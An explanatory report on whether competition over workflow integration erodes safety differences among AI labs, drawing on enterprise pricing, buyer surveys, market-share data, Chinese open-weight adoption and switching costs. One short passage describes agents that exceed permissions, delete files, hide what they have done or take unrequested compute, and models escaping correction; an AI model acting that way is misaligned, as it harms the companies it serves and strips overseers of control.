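# Does competition over workflow integration erode safety differences among AI labs?

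## What companies buy when they buy an AI assistant, and what safety means in that purchase

An AI assistant for business is software that uses a general-purpose AI model to answer questions, draft documents, write code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a company's own systems. The models come from a handful of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable of these models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of a $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

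Labs differ in how long they test a model before release, what they block it from doing and how closely they watch its use. Whether those differences last depends partly on how companies choose an assistant. A safer lab has an advantage if companies avoid suppliers they think of as risky, but it may gain nothing from being safer if they pick an assistant because it fits their software, performs well and costs little.

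### Three ways to buy

The most basic way to buy AI is to pay for usage. A company's programmers connect their own software to a lab's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The lab charges for each token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the lab's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. A job in which the model reads half a million tokens of contracts and writes 50,000 tokens of notes costs $6. Customers pay double the rate for answers up to 2.5 times as fast, and 10% more for processing inside the United States. Safeguards against misuse come with the model and have no separate price.

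A company that wants a ready-made assistant for its staff pays by the seat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists a standard seat at $20 per user per month on an annual plan, or $25 month by month, and a premium seat, which has higher usage limits, at $100 or $125. OpenAI promises not to train its models on the workspace's data. A customer needs a negotiated contract to pay by purchase order or to get "zero data retention", which means the supplier keeps no copy of what staff typed or what the model answered. Some larger contracts now combine seats with charges for usage. Under OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, certain ChatGPT Enterprise customers pay by the token.

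Companies also get AI through software they already have. Google (2025) added Gemini to the Business and Enterprise plans of Workspace, its office suite, stopped selling it as an add-on, and changed the plans' prices, so Workspace customers no longer had to buy AI separately. Microsoft began selling a bigger bundle on May 1, 2026. According to the company's blog post *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (2026), the bundle costs $99 per user per month and includes the office suite, security and identity software, the Copilot assistant, and a console for supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier* reports that Copilot offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The customer chooses Microsoft before choosing a lab, and may not choose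 a lab at all.

Any of these purchases can grow into workflow integration, which means connecting an assistant to a company's software, data, permissions and routines so that work runs through it. Labs have a financial reason to push for this. Several observers quoted by Brookings describe the models as commodities, close in capability and quick to copy, which would leave the better margins in the applications built on them. Anthropic has moved into applications with its programming tool Claude Code and, in February 2026, with tools for legal and financial work. But the newest models still differ too much in performance to be called commodities, and buyers can choose between them based on the task. In Anthropic's own comparisons, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, against 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly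 higher than Fable on a test of business workflows.

### Who takes part in the decision

The department that will use the assistant wants it to do the work. IT staff ask whether it connects to the systems they run. Security staff want to know where the data goes and what the assistant can access. Lawyers read the terms on data use and liability, and procurement compares offers and negotiates the price.

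The research firm Forrester surveyed nearly 18,000 business buyers about purchases of all kinds. Its report, *The State Of Business Buying*, found that an average of 13 people inside the company and nine outside it have some influence on a decision. The buying group itself has 14 members when the product includes generative AI features, compared with seven when it does not. Procurement staff act as decision-makers 53% of the time. More than 60% of buyers had paid for some form of trial, and only a little over a third planned to go on to the full version with the same provider.

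A trial can show whether an assistant does the job, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred thousand uses, or one that hurts somebody outside the company. Nobody in the buying group is responsible for representing those outsiders, though the lawyers come closest because they worry about lawsuits. If the AI came bundled with an office suite, the group may never have met to discuss it.

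### Four meanings of "safety"

Suppliers use "safety", and related words such as "trust", for at least four different things. For a purchase, the important difference among them is who suffers when each one fails. Buyer-borne harm falls on the company that bought the system, such as a data leak or a botched task. Third-party harm falls on people outside the sale and can be catastrophic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

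Security departments usually take safety to mean data security and compliance. For Gemini in Workspace, Google cites SOC reports (outside auditors' reports on a supplier's controls), international standards for information security and for managing AI, and help with meeting HIPAA, the US law on health records. The buyer bears most of the harm when this kind of safety fails. Leaked patient files also hurt the patients, but privacy law and the courts shift much of that loss back to the hospital that bought the software.

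Reliability means that the assistant consistently gets the work right. If it misreads a contract or invents a figure in a forecast, the buyer usually loses money or spends hours checking the work. A customer who gets bad advice from a company's chatbot is a third party, but can complain, ask for a refund or leave.

A lab that makes its agents behave well protects both its customers and outsiders. An agent with access to a company's accounts can delete files, spend money, exceed its permissions or hide what it has done, and the company is the first to be harmed. An agent that takes computing power for a task nobody requested also raises the company's bills, but the same tendency is a danger to outsiders in a more capable model, or in one that can reach other people's systems. Microsoft already sells part of this protection. Its Agent 365 console, which monitors and restricts agents, including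 those from other suppliers, costs $15 per user per month when bought on its own. Microsoft receives that money whichever lab trained the model.

The last kind of safety is protecting outsiders from misuse and loss of control. This means stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and stopping the model itself from acting beyond anyone's ability to correct it. These harms fall almost entirely on third parties, and preventing them is central to what researchers mean by AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including both unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Experts and buyers can mean very different things by "safety". Privacy, for example, takes up much of a security department's attention, but the report dropped it from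 its scope after the 2025 edition.

Protecting outsiders can make the product worse for the customer. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, the system passes it to a less capable model. A legitimate laboratory whose question is flagged gets a weaker answer for the same subscription price, unless it applies for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme.

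The two kinds of safety also conflict directly over data. Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of data from its Fable models so that it can monitor for dangerous use, which is a security problem for a bank with a zero-retention rule. Anthropic plans to solve this by running the monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can keep using the models with zero retention and add the monitoring later, so for now their security requirements take priority over Anthropic's monitoring. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45% over three months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers that slow and partly blames the retention issue. He also blames unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, so the growth figure doesn't show how much the retention policy alone affected growth.

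A reputation for safety may rest on one meaning of the word and be little guide to the others. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that present technology can do, including ordinary chatbot errors.

### What it means for safety differences to shrink

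Safety differentiation here means real differences between labs in how safe their models and practices are, whether or not customers notice them. It can shrink because less safe labs improve or because safer labs get worse. Suppose one lab's model causes one serious incident per million tasks and another's causes five. The difference disappears if the second lab improves until its model also causes one, which leaves everyone better off. It also disappears if the first lab cuts its testing until its model causes five, but then the world has lost the safer option. Any assessment therefore has to consider how safe each lab is, as well as the gap between them.

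A careful lab might keep its standards and lose its customers to a less safe competitor. The safety difference between the two labs would then be as large as before, but more of the world's work would run through the less safe model.

### The argument and the case against it

The claim that competition over integration wears safety differences away, and does so by pulling the careful lab down, is a chain of four links:

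1. Buyers give safety little weight. They choose by fit, performance and price, and the safety they do check is mostly the kind that protects themselves.
2. Integration keeps them from leaving. Moving to another supplier means rebuilding connections, permissions and habits, and a somewhat safer rival is seldom worth that cost.
3. Labs therefore earn little by being safer than their rivals.
4. Rivalry then punishes the lab that spends on safety or waits. Its rivals put the same money into performance, release sooner and sign up customers who will be hard to win back.

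If every lab reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety or releases early because of the others, and all end up with less safety than they would jointly choose. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, grew concerned while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he described Anthropic as under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said its safety work made that pressure harder to bear. He has an interest in presenting his company as the careful one, but his remark is some evidence that safety doesn't simply pay for itself.

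Several steps in this chain could fail. Brookings argues that customers do switch when the advantage is large enough or when a supplier cuts them off, which would weaken the second step. The third and fourth steps assume that labs act on financial incentives, which may not fully hold for Anthropic, at least, because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty may strengthen the board's commitment to that purpose, but it doesn't bring in revenue.

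The contrary thesis is that buyers' fear of failures pushes every lab to become safer. A company that lets an AI system handle payments or customer records could lose a great deal if the system fails, and the manager who approved the purchase could lose their job. Such a company will prefer the supplier with the fewest failures. Rivals then have to copy the safer lab's methods to win back business, and safety differences shrink because everyone improves. On this view, integration helps because the deeper an assistant reaches into a company, the more damage a failure does, and the more the buyer should be willing to pay to avoid one.

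Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that she believes the market will reward safe AI. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, and she compared the lab's publication of its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's release of crash-test studies. She argued that what Anthropic sells becomes something like a minimum standard for the market. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the emphasis on safety with helping the company win over big business, and an August article in Fortune (2026) describes it as an assurance to corporate buyers that Claude carries less risk than its competitors. Menlo estimated that Anthropic held 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI at 27%. That lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reputation for caution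 drives customers away, but Anthropic also had a very successful programming tool, and market share alone cannot show how much each contributed.

The crash-test comparison works well for harms that fall on the buyer, because crash tests measure how well a car protects the people inside it. Misuse and loss of control are more like the danger a car poses to pedestrians, because they can harm people other than the buyer. A driver may sincerely want pedestrians to be safe but still not pay much more for a car with a softer bonnet.

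## What buyers say they choose by, and what they choose

The argument starts from the claim that buyers give safety little weight. Their spending is consistent with this, since it follows performance, price and fit with existing software more closely than it follows any lab's reputation for caution. Surveys seem to contradict the claim, because managers asked why they chose or changed an AI supplier rank security and privacy near the top, usually above price. But most of those answers are about the company's own data.

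### What buyers tell pollsters

The most encouraging result for a safety-minded lab comes from a 2024 market report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024). The reasons organisations most often gave for moving to a new language model were "security and safety considerations" (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Respondents could evidently name several reasons, and only five points separate the first from the fourth, so the order means little. The report also mentions some customers who actually switched, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Claude became the best model available.

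Menlo's next survey seems to reverse the order. *Changing of the guard*, an article on the German technology site heise, lists the reasons for changing provider in mid-2025 as performance (61%), price (36%) and security and compliance (22%). Menlo Ventures (2025) argues that companies change models for performance, not price, but the text of its report does not include those percentages.

The two surveys differ too much to show that interest in safety halved in a year. The answer option had changed from "security and safety" to "security and compliance", so somebody worried about how a model behaves no longer had an obvious answer to choose. The 2025 respondents were 150 technical decision-makers building AI applications, some of them at start-ups, who may well care more about performance than a bank's lawyers do. Only 11% of them, or 16 or 17 people, had changed vendor in the past year.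 If Menlo asked only those people the question, the 22% who cited security were three or four people.

Other firms have surveyed larger groups. Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) covers 876 decision-makers, apparently surveyed in the second half of 2024. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers 3,003 American managers polled in July 2026, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Both firms sell research to businesses, including technology suppliers. The trade publication VentureBeat runs smaller monthly surveys. One of them, reported in Plumb's *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (2026), covered 107 companies that use software to coordinate AI agents.

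| Survey and question | Quality or performance | Security and privacy | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo 2024, as quoted by Willison: reasons for moving to a new model | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Menlo 2025, as reported by heise: reasons for changing provider | 61% | 22% | 36% |
| Futurum Group: criteria for choosing a supplier | 52% (expertise in AI) | 51% | 45% |
| Morning Consult, largest companies: factors rated "very important" | 78% | 75% | 52% |
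| Morning Consult, largest companies that had changed their set-up: major reasons | 49% | 48% | 22% |
| Plumb: top consideration in buying an agent platform | 15% (reliability in use) | 17% | 4% |

A manager who rates 12 factors one at a time, as in Morning Consult's survey, can call every one of them very important, and few people will tell a pollster that security isn't. The reasons companies gave for changing their set-up are better evidence because they concern something the company did, but people also rationalize their decisions afterwards.

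VentureBeat's question comes closer to a real choice, because each respondent apparently gave a single answer (the shares add up to 100%). Flexibility came first with 29%. Security and permissions, reliability in use, and control over what agents do drew a combined 47%, against 4% for total cost. This is fairly good evidence that companies value protecting themselves when an agent has access to their systems. But the sample is small and the results are unstable. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, notes that the leading platform in these surveys was Microsoft's in the spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August, as the mix of respondents changed.

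None of these surveys requires buyers to trade money or performance for more safety. In a choice experiment, researchers would have each buyer choose between pairs of hypothetical offers that differ in price, performance, data terms and a safety measure, such as how thoroughly the lab tests for dangerous misuse. From many such choices, they could estimate how much more, if anything, a buyer would pay for the better-tested model.

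Supply Chain Dive reports on a survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by the software review site G2. More than two-thirds said they would pay a premium for AI capabilities if the supplier could show that the capabilities were worth it, and nearly half of the enterprise buyers said they had changed software providers to get better AI features.

Buyers ask for integration when they describe what they want in their own words. For *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, the investor Mallun Yen (2026) surveyed 123 senior managers and executives. They wanted tools that connect to their existing systems, tools that carry out whole tasks without waiting for a person, and expertise in their field. They had almost no tolerance for errors in finance and law. Yet about 70% did not measure what AI was doing for them, and a company that cannot tell whether its assistant saves time would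 struggle to compare how safely two assistants behave.

Large companies also tend to prefer suppliers they already have. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 vice presidents and top executives at very large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI. It found that 65% preferred an incumbent's product when one was available. An incumbent is a supplier already established in a company's systems, such as Microsoft in office software. The executives' reasons were trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. The sample was not random, and the executives probably come from companies further ahead with AI than most. Integration and procurement have nothing to do with safety, but trust might.

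### What "security", "trust" and "compliance" cover

To a finance director, a secure AI system is often one whose supplier will not keep the company's data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that data retention terms can now matter more than benchmark scores. Security means much the same in Andreessen Horowitz's surveys. a16z (2025) found that large companies were more willing than small ones to adopt models they could run on their own premises, typically for reasons that included data security and compliance. By January 2026, Wang and colleagues were citing data security as one reason over a third of companies preferred closed models, which stay under the lab's control. Concern about data security led buyers to opposite kinds of supplier, and in neither case did it involve how readily a model would help someone attack a power grid.

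"Trust" is similar. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of rising trust in the labs that about 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted by the labs themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024. These companies trust OpenAI or Anthropic to look after their documents, but nobody asked whether they also trust them to keep a dangerous model under control.

"Compliance" covers people other than the buyer, but only as far as the law makes the buyer responsible for them. A hospital is responsible for its patients' records, but not for what a stranger in another country does with the same model. Buyers also differ in how much weight they give compliance. In Morning Consult's poll, 73% of managers at the largest companies called legal, risk and compliance requirements very important, while only 17% of Futurum Group's respondents looked for expertise in regulatory compliance when choosing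 a supplier.

Suppose two labs offer the same contract, the same data terms and equally reliable assistants, but only one spends three months testing whether its model could help to make a biological weapon. Every manager in these surveys could truthfully say that security mattered most in the purchase and still have no preference between the two labs. A high score for security is therefore no evidence either way about whether buyers would reward a lab for preventing harm to third parties, because the managers weren't asked about that.

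A factor can also rank high in a survey but do little to decide who wins the contract because much of what security staff check is an entry requirement. A bank that insists on an outside audit and a promise not to train on its data will reject any supplier that lacks either, and its managers will sincerely describe security as essential. But the remaining suppliers all meet those requirements, so the bank has to choose among them by something else. A lab therefore gains a lot by meeting such requirements but may gain nothing by greatly exceeding them.

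### Who is winning the market

Spending is stronger evidence than opinion, but the figures come from sources with their own interests and gaps. Two investors each report that a lab it has invested in leads the market. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs at 55%, up from 40% a year before. OpenAI rose from 27% to 31%, and Google fell from 21% to 9%. The page carrying the report also congratulates Anthropic on its stock market flotation, "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, found in January that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

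The figures from Wang and colleagues and from Menlo may differ because they cover different markets, rather than because of bias. Wang and colleagues surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a great many tokens. Menlo's share covers spending through APIs, so a lab can lead in one market and trail in the other.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see what its customers buy. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, its economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses on its platform paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian attributes the rise to a good coding tool and a popular consumer agent. He adds that SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing power,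 but does not cite safety as a reason for the rise.

Ramp's data leaves out large companies that manage their spending elsewhere, and their choices look quite different. In Morning Consult's poll, 73% of the largest companies had approved or were using Microsoft's Copilot, against 47% for Gemini, 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% for Claude. The poll counts companies regardless of how much they use each product, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's lead in spending. But it does show how much a supplier can benefit from already selling other products to a company.

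### The revolt over AI bills

In Morning Consult's poll, cost ranked eighth of 12 factors at the largest companies and last at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees. Companies' complaints about their bills in 2026 suggest that it matters more than that. Agents are largely responsible for those bills. They keep working and using tokens after the person who started them has gone home, so spending rises with the amount of work done rather than the number of staff. Agents now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures.

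Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes companies in "sticker shock". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That is a single second-hand story, but there is broader evidence. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that more than half of businesses faced significantly higher AI costs than they had expected, even though the price of a token had come down.

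Buyers' stated priorities have also begun to change. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of 102 respondents in September named cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August. This was the only statistically significant change from August.

Companies gave a stronger sign when a lab charged more for its best model. Anthropic's Fable 5 was widely considered the most advanced on the market in the summer of 2026 and cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Kharazian takes this to mean that businesses will not pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

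But in his own later figures, the newest and most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from 67.7% in September. Menlo Ventures also estimates that the three leading labs receive 69% of the money companies spend on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Companies evidently do pay for capability, up to a limit that depends on the task.

This is awkward for a careful lab, because testing, monitoring and safeguards cost money that must come out of its profit or go into its prices. Buyers can at least see what a more capable model does with a difficult piece of code. If they hesitate to pay double for that, they seem unlikely to pay much for a lower risk of an event they will probably never observe.

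### Cheap Chinese models

Companies that find the leading labs too expensive can use open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. They are cheap and capable but come with a well-known security worry, which makes them a useful test of revealed preference, meaning what buyers' purchases show about their priorities as opposed to what they say.

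In mid-2025, worry about Chinese suppliers seemed to be affecting which models companies used. Menlo Ventures found that open models handled 13% of AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. It gave three reasons: companies were reluctant to use Chinese suppliers' APIs, open models were difficult to set up, and they trailed the best closed models by nine to 12 months.

Open models accounted for 19% of US companies' token use by September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, according to Menlo data from a poll of about 400 US decision-makers. The Chinese news site Guancha gives the details in *89% of US Companies' Open-Source Model Bill Goes to Chinese AI* (2026). Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, accounted for 61% of spending on open models. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, had 7%.

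Open models nonetheless received only 4% of companies' spending on models, because they cost less. Their average price is about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. If 19% of tokens come from open models, their share of spending is (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70), or about 4%. Spending therefore overstates how much the leading labs dominate the work that companies run through AI.

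The Republican chairs of two US House committees investigated the trend and published a report on November 20, 2026. It concluded that cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs compare the situation to network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat to American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it for years because it was affordable and it worked.

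The companies in the report include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb's versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, help to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid the developers nothing, so figures for payments to labs leave out some of the heaviest use.

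Buyers addressed part of the security problem. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But a model may still behave in ways its users don't expect, and the chairs warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Companies dealt with the risk to their own data, which they understood and could fix cheaply, and used the models without resolving the risk of unexpected behaviour.

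Some buyers may not know what kind of model they chose. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of respondents could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most companies that ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese lab. A company that doesn't know which lab trained its model cannot be giving much weight to how carefully that lab tested it.

Even so, the adoption of Chinese models is weaker evidence that buyers disregard safety than it first appears. The House report came out after companies had adopted the models, so their choice doesn't show that they defied its advice, and the report is largely about national security and dependence on China. Much of the work is also harmless to outsiders. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to its own model, built on Qwen. Its chief technology officer said a specialised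 open model could do the work at lower cost. A company could care a great deal about catastrophic risk and still see no reason to buy an expensive model to review documents. The move does show that Anthropic's reputation for safety was not enough to keep the work.

### Did Anthropic win on safety or on coding?

Anthropic's lead is the best argument that buyers choose by safety, but Anthropic is both the lab best known for its caution and the maker of the most popular models for programming. Either could help explain its lead, and we can't tell from its total sales how much each contributed.

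The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that companies chose it for coding. Anthropic already presented itself as the safety-minded lab in 2023, when it had 12% of companies' spending on language models. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, put its share at 24% in 2024, and it kept growing in 2025. Menlo Ventures dates the start of the rise to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's reputation for safety was much the same before and after that date, but its models had become much better at writing code.

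Menlo's own explanation for Anthropic's rise is also about coding. Tully and colleagues say the rise was driven by Anthropic's "remarkably durable dominance" in that market, where it had an estimated 54% share against 21% for OpenAI and had led the coding rankings almost continuously for 18 months. Menlo gave this explanation even though it owns part of Anthropic and would benefit if customers believed that safety was a reason to buy Claude.

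Coding also makes up a large part of what companies buy. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies on the platform. Most of those businesses are venture-backed and work in technology, finance and technical services. Overall market share therefore mainly reflects the preferences of engineers at a fairly small number of firms, and is weak evidence of how a hospital or an insurer chooses.

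In January, Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives pointed to rapid gains in capability, while OpenAI led in customer support and general-purpose chatbots. If buyers chose mainly on safety, Anthropic might be expected to do best where a mistake reaches the public. The finding is only weak evidence that they don't, because companies adopted chatbots early, when OpenAI had few rivals, and many have stayed with what they installed first.

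Spending data from September 2026 is a little more telling. In the week of September 7, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, and a chart of Ramp's data showed OpenAI's Astra overtaking Fable, as Marshall reports. Anthropic still led in Ramp's count of paying businesses and was gaining slightly faster. But spending shifted within weeks of a rival releasing a strong new model, much faster than reputations for safety usually change.

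Anthropic's reputation may still have helped, for example by getting Claude through a bank's security and legal reviews before the engineers chose it for its code. The work of making a model follow instructions and stay within its permissions may also make it better at helping programmers, in which case some of Claude's success in coding comes from safety research. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare two labs with equally good coding tools but different safety practices, or observe how customers respond when a lab changes only its safeguards.

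## How far integration ties a company to one supplier

In September 2026, spending on AI models shifted towards OpenAI within weeks of a new release. This may still be consistent with the argument's second link, that integration keeps companies from leaving their suppliers, because companies readily send new work to another lab but seldom move work that already runs well on one model. Companies may also depend less on the lab than on the application their staff use, such as an office suite or a programming tool.

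A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up once to move from one supplier to another. A customer is locked in when this cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better supplier. Suppose a move would cost an insurer $200,000, and a better model would save it $100,000 a year. The move pays for itself in two years if the new supplier stays ahead that long. If the old supplier catches up after six months, the insurer has saved only $50,000 and is $150,000 worse off. Rapid progress can therefore make companies less willing to move, because a new supplier's lead may end before the savings cover the switching cost.

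### What it costs to leave

Most switching costs come from the ordinary work of making an assistant useful. If the insurer wants an assistant to summarise claims, its programmers first connect it to the claims database, the document store and the email system. Each connector is software that translates between the assistant and one system. The programmers also decide what the assistant may read, what it may change and on whose authority it acts. A new supplier may need different connectors. Even if the old ones still work, someone has to set the permissions again and check them.

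Staff also adjust the prompts, the model's standing instructions for handling a claim, whenever the model gets something wrong. After a few months the prompts are full of corrections for that model's weaknesses. Another model has different weaknesses, and may follow the same instruction too literally or not at all. To find out, the insurer has to run the new model through its test cases, many of which staff probably wrote in response to the old model's mistakes. Upgrading to the same lab's next model also requires some of this work, but no new contract and usually no new connectors.

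Some assistants also store notes on earlier conversations and each user's preferences. The insurer can take its own documents to a new supplier, but the notes may be in a form that only the old supplier's software can use. Staff have also learned, for example, which claims to give the assistant and which of its answers to check. Relearning this with a new assistant takes time that companies rarely budget for.

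Security and legal review involves little programming but can take months. The insurer's staff read the new supplier's audit reports, negotiate data terms and settle who pays if something goes wrong. Much of this work is done once per supplier rather than for each task, so a lab already approved for one use needs less review for the next.

Suppliers create the remaining costs on purpose. A company that committed to a certain volume for a discount may lose the discount, or pay for unused tokens, if it leaves early. If the assistant was bundled with other software, dropping it may save no money. The cost of a volume commitment ends with the contract, but the cost of retuning prompts tends to grow the longer a company stays.

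MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, notes that the large fixed costs of AI drive companies' decisions about what to automate. A company that changes supplier pays some of those fixed costs again.

### What grows when assistants become agents

Most of these costs rise if the insurer replaces its assistant with an agent that settles claims. An assistant that summarises claims only needs to read documents, but an agent that pays claimants needs authority to change records and send money, a limit on each payment, a person who approves exceptions, and some way to undo mistakes. If the insurer switches supplier, security staff have to review all of this again.

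Testing probably grows the most. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to settle a claim and gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors independent of one another. It then completes 67% of claims without a mistake (0.99^40), but only 45% if its accuracy per step falls to 98%. A difference between two models that is too small to notice in a chat can make an agent unusable, so the insurer has to test whole claims from start to finish. Agents may also store more memory, such as records of how they handled unusual cases. Companies also have more reason to sign large volume commitments, because agents use far more tokens.

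Staff habits may matter less with agents, since employees who no longer type requests have less to relearn. Agents can also make the technical part of a move much cheaper, because a programming agent can rewrite connectors, adapt prompts and run thousands of tests overnight. The insurer itself must still decide whether to trust a new supplier's agent with its money.

This affects even a buyer that cares a lot about safety. An agent from a more careful lab may be safer in general, but the insurer would need a few months to learn to catch its mistakes. A cautious security department may therefore prefer to keep the agent it knows.

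### What companies actually do

Economists have begun to study these ties through usage records. The most detailed analysis, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), examines which models business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service used from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over three-quarters to slightly more than half over that period. Among firms that used at least two models in June 2025, most put more than 90% of their usage on one of them. A substantial share used a second model for at least 15% of their usage, but Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out other models, not assigning different models to different tasks.

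These figures are a poor measure of loyalty to a lab. Azure's closed models came mainly from OpenAI at the time, so a firm that used two OpenAI models counted as using several models. The researchers could also see only Azure usage, so a firm that used GPT-4o there and Claude on Amazon's cloud counted as using one model. The 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, lists only OpenRouter as a data source in its abstract and leaves out the Azure result. That result is now about 18 months old.

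OpenRouter offers a wider choice of labs, and their shares of usage there look much less stable. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. Ten models that did not exist in February accounted for about 60% of usage in December. In the journal version, they also report frequent turnover among the leaders.

The market leader can change often even if few customers leave, because the market is growing so fast. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that usage on OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. If a lab handled 25 billion of the original 50 billion and kept every customer at the same level of use, its share would fall from 50% to 10% if all the new usage went to other labs.

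Usage after new releases is consistent with this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models such as GPT-4o. Two Gemini releases attracted a lot of use without a visible drop in the use of other models. But total usage doesn't show what individual customers did, and in a growing market a supplier can lose new business to a rival without its own usage falling. Demirer and colleagues observed that demand for Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model stopped rising as use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. Some existing customers may have switched to Gemini while others took their place, or new customers may have chosen Gemini instead.

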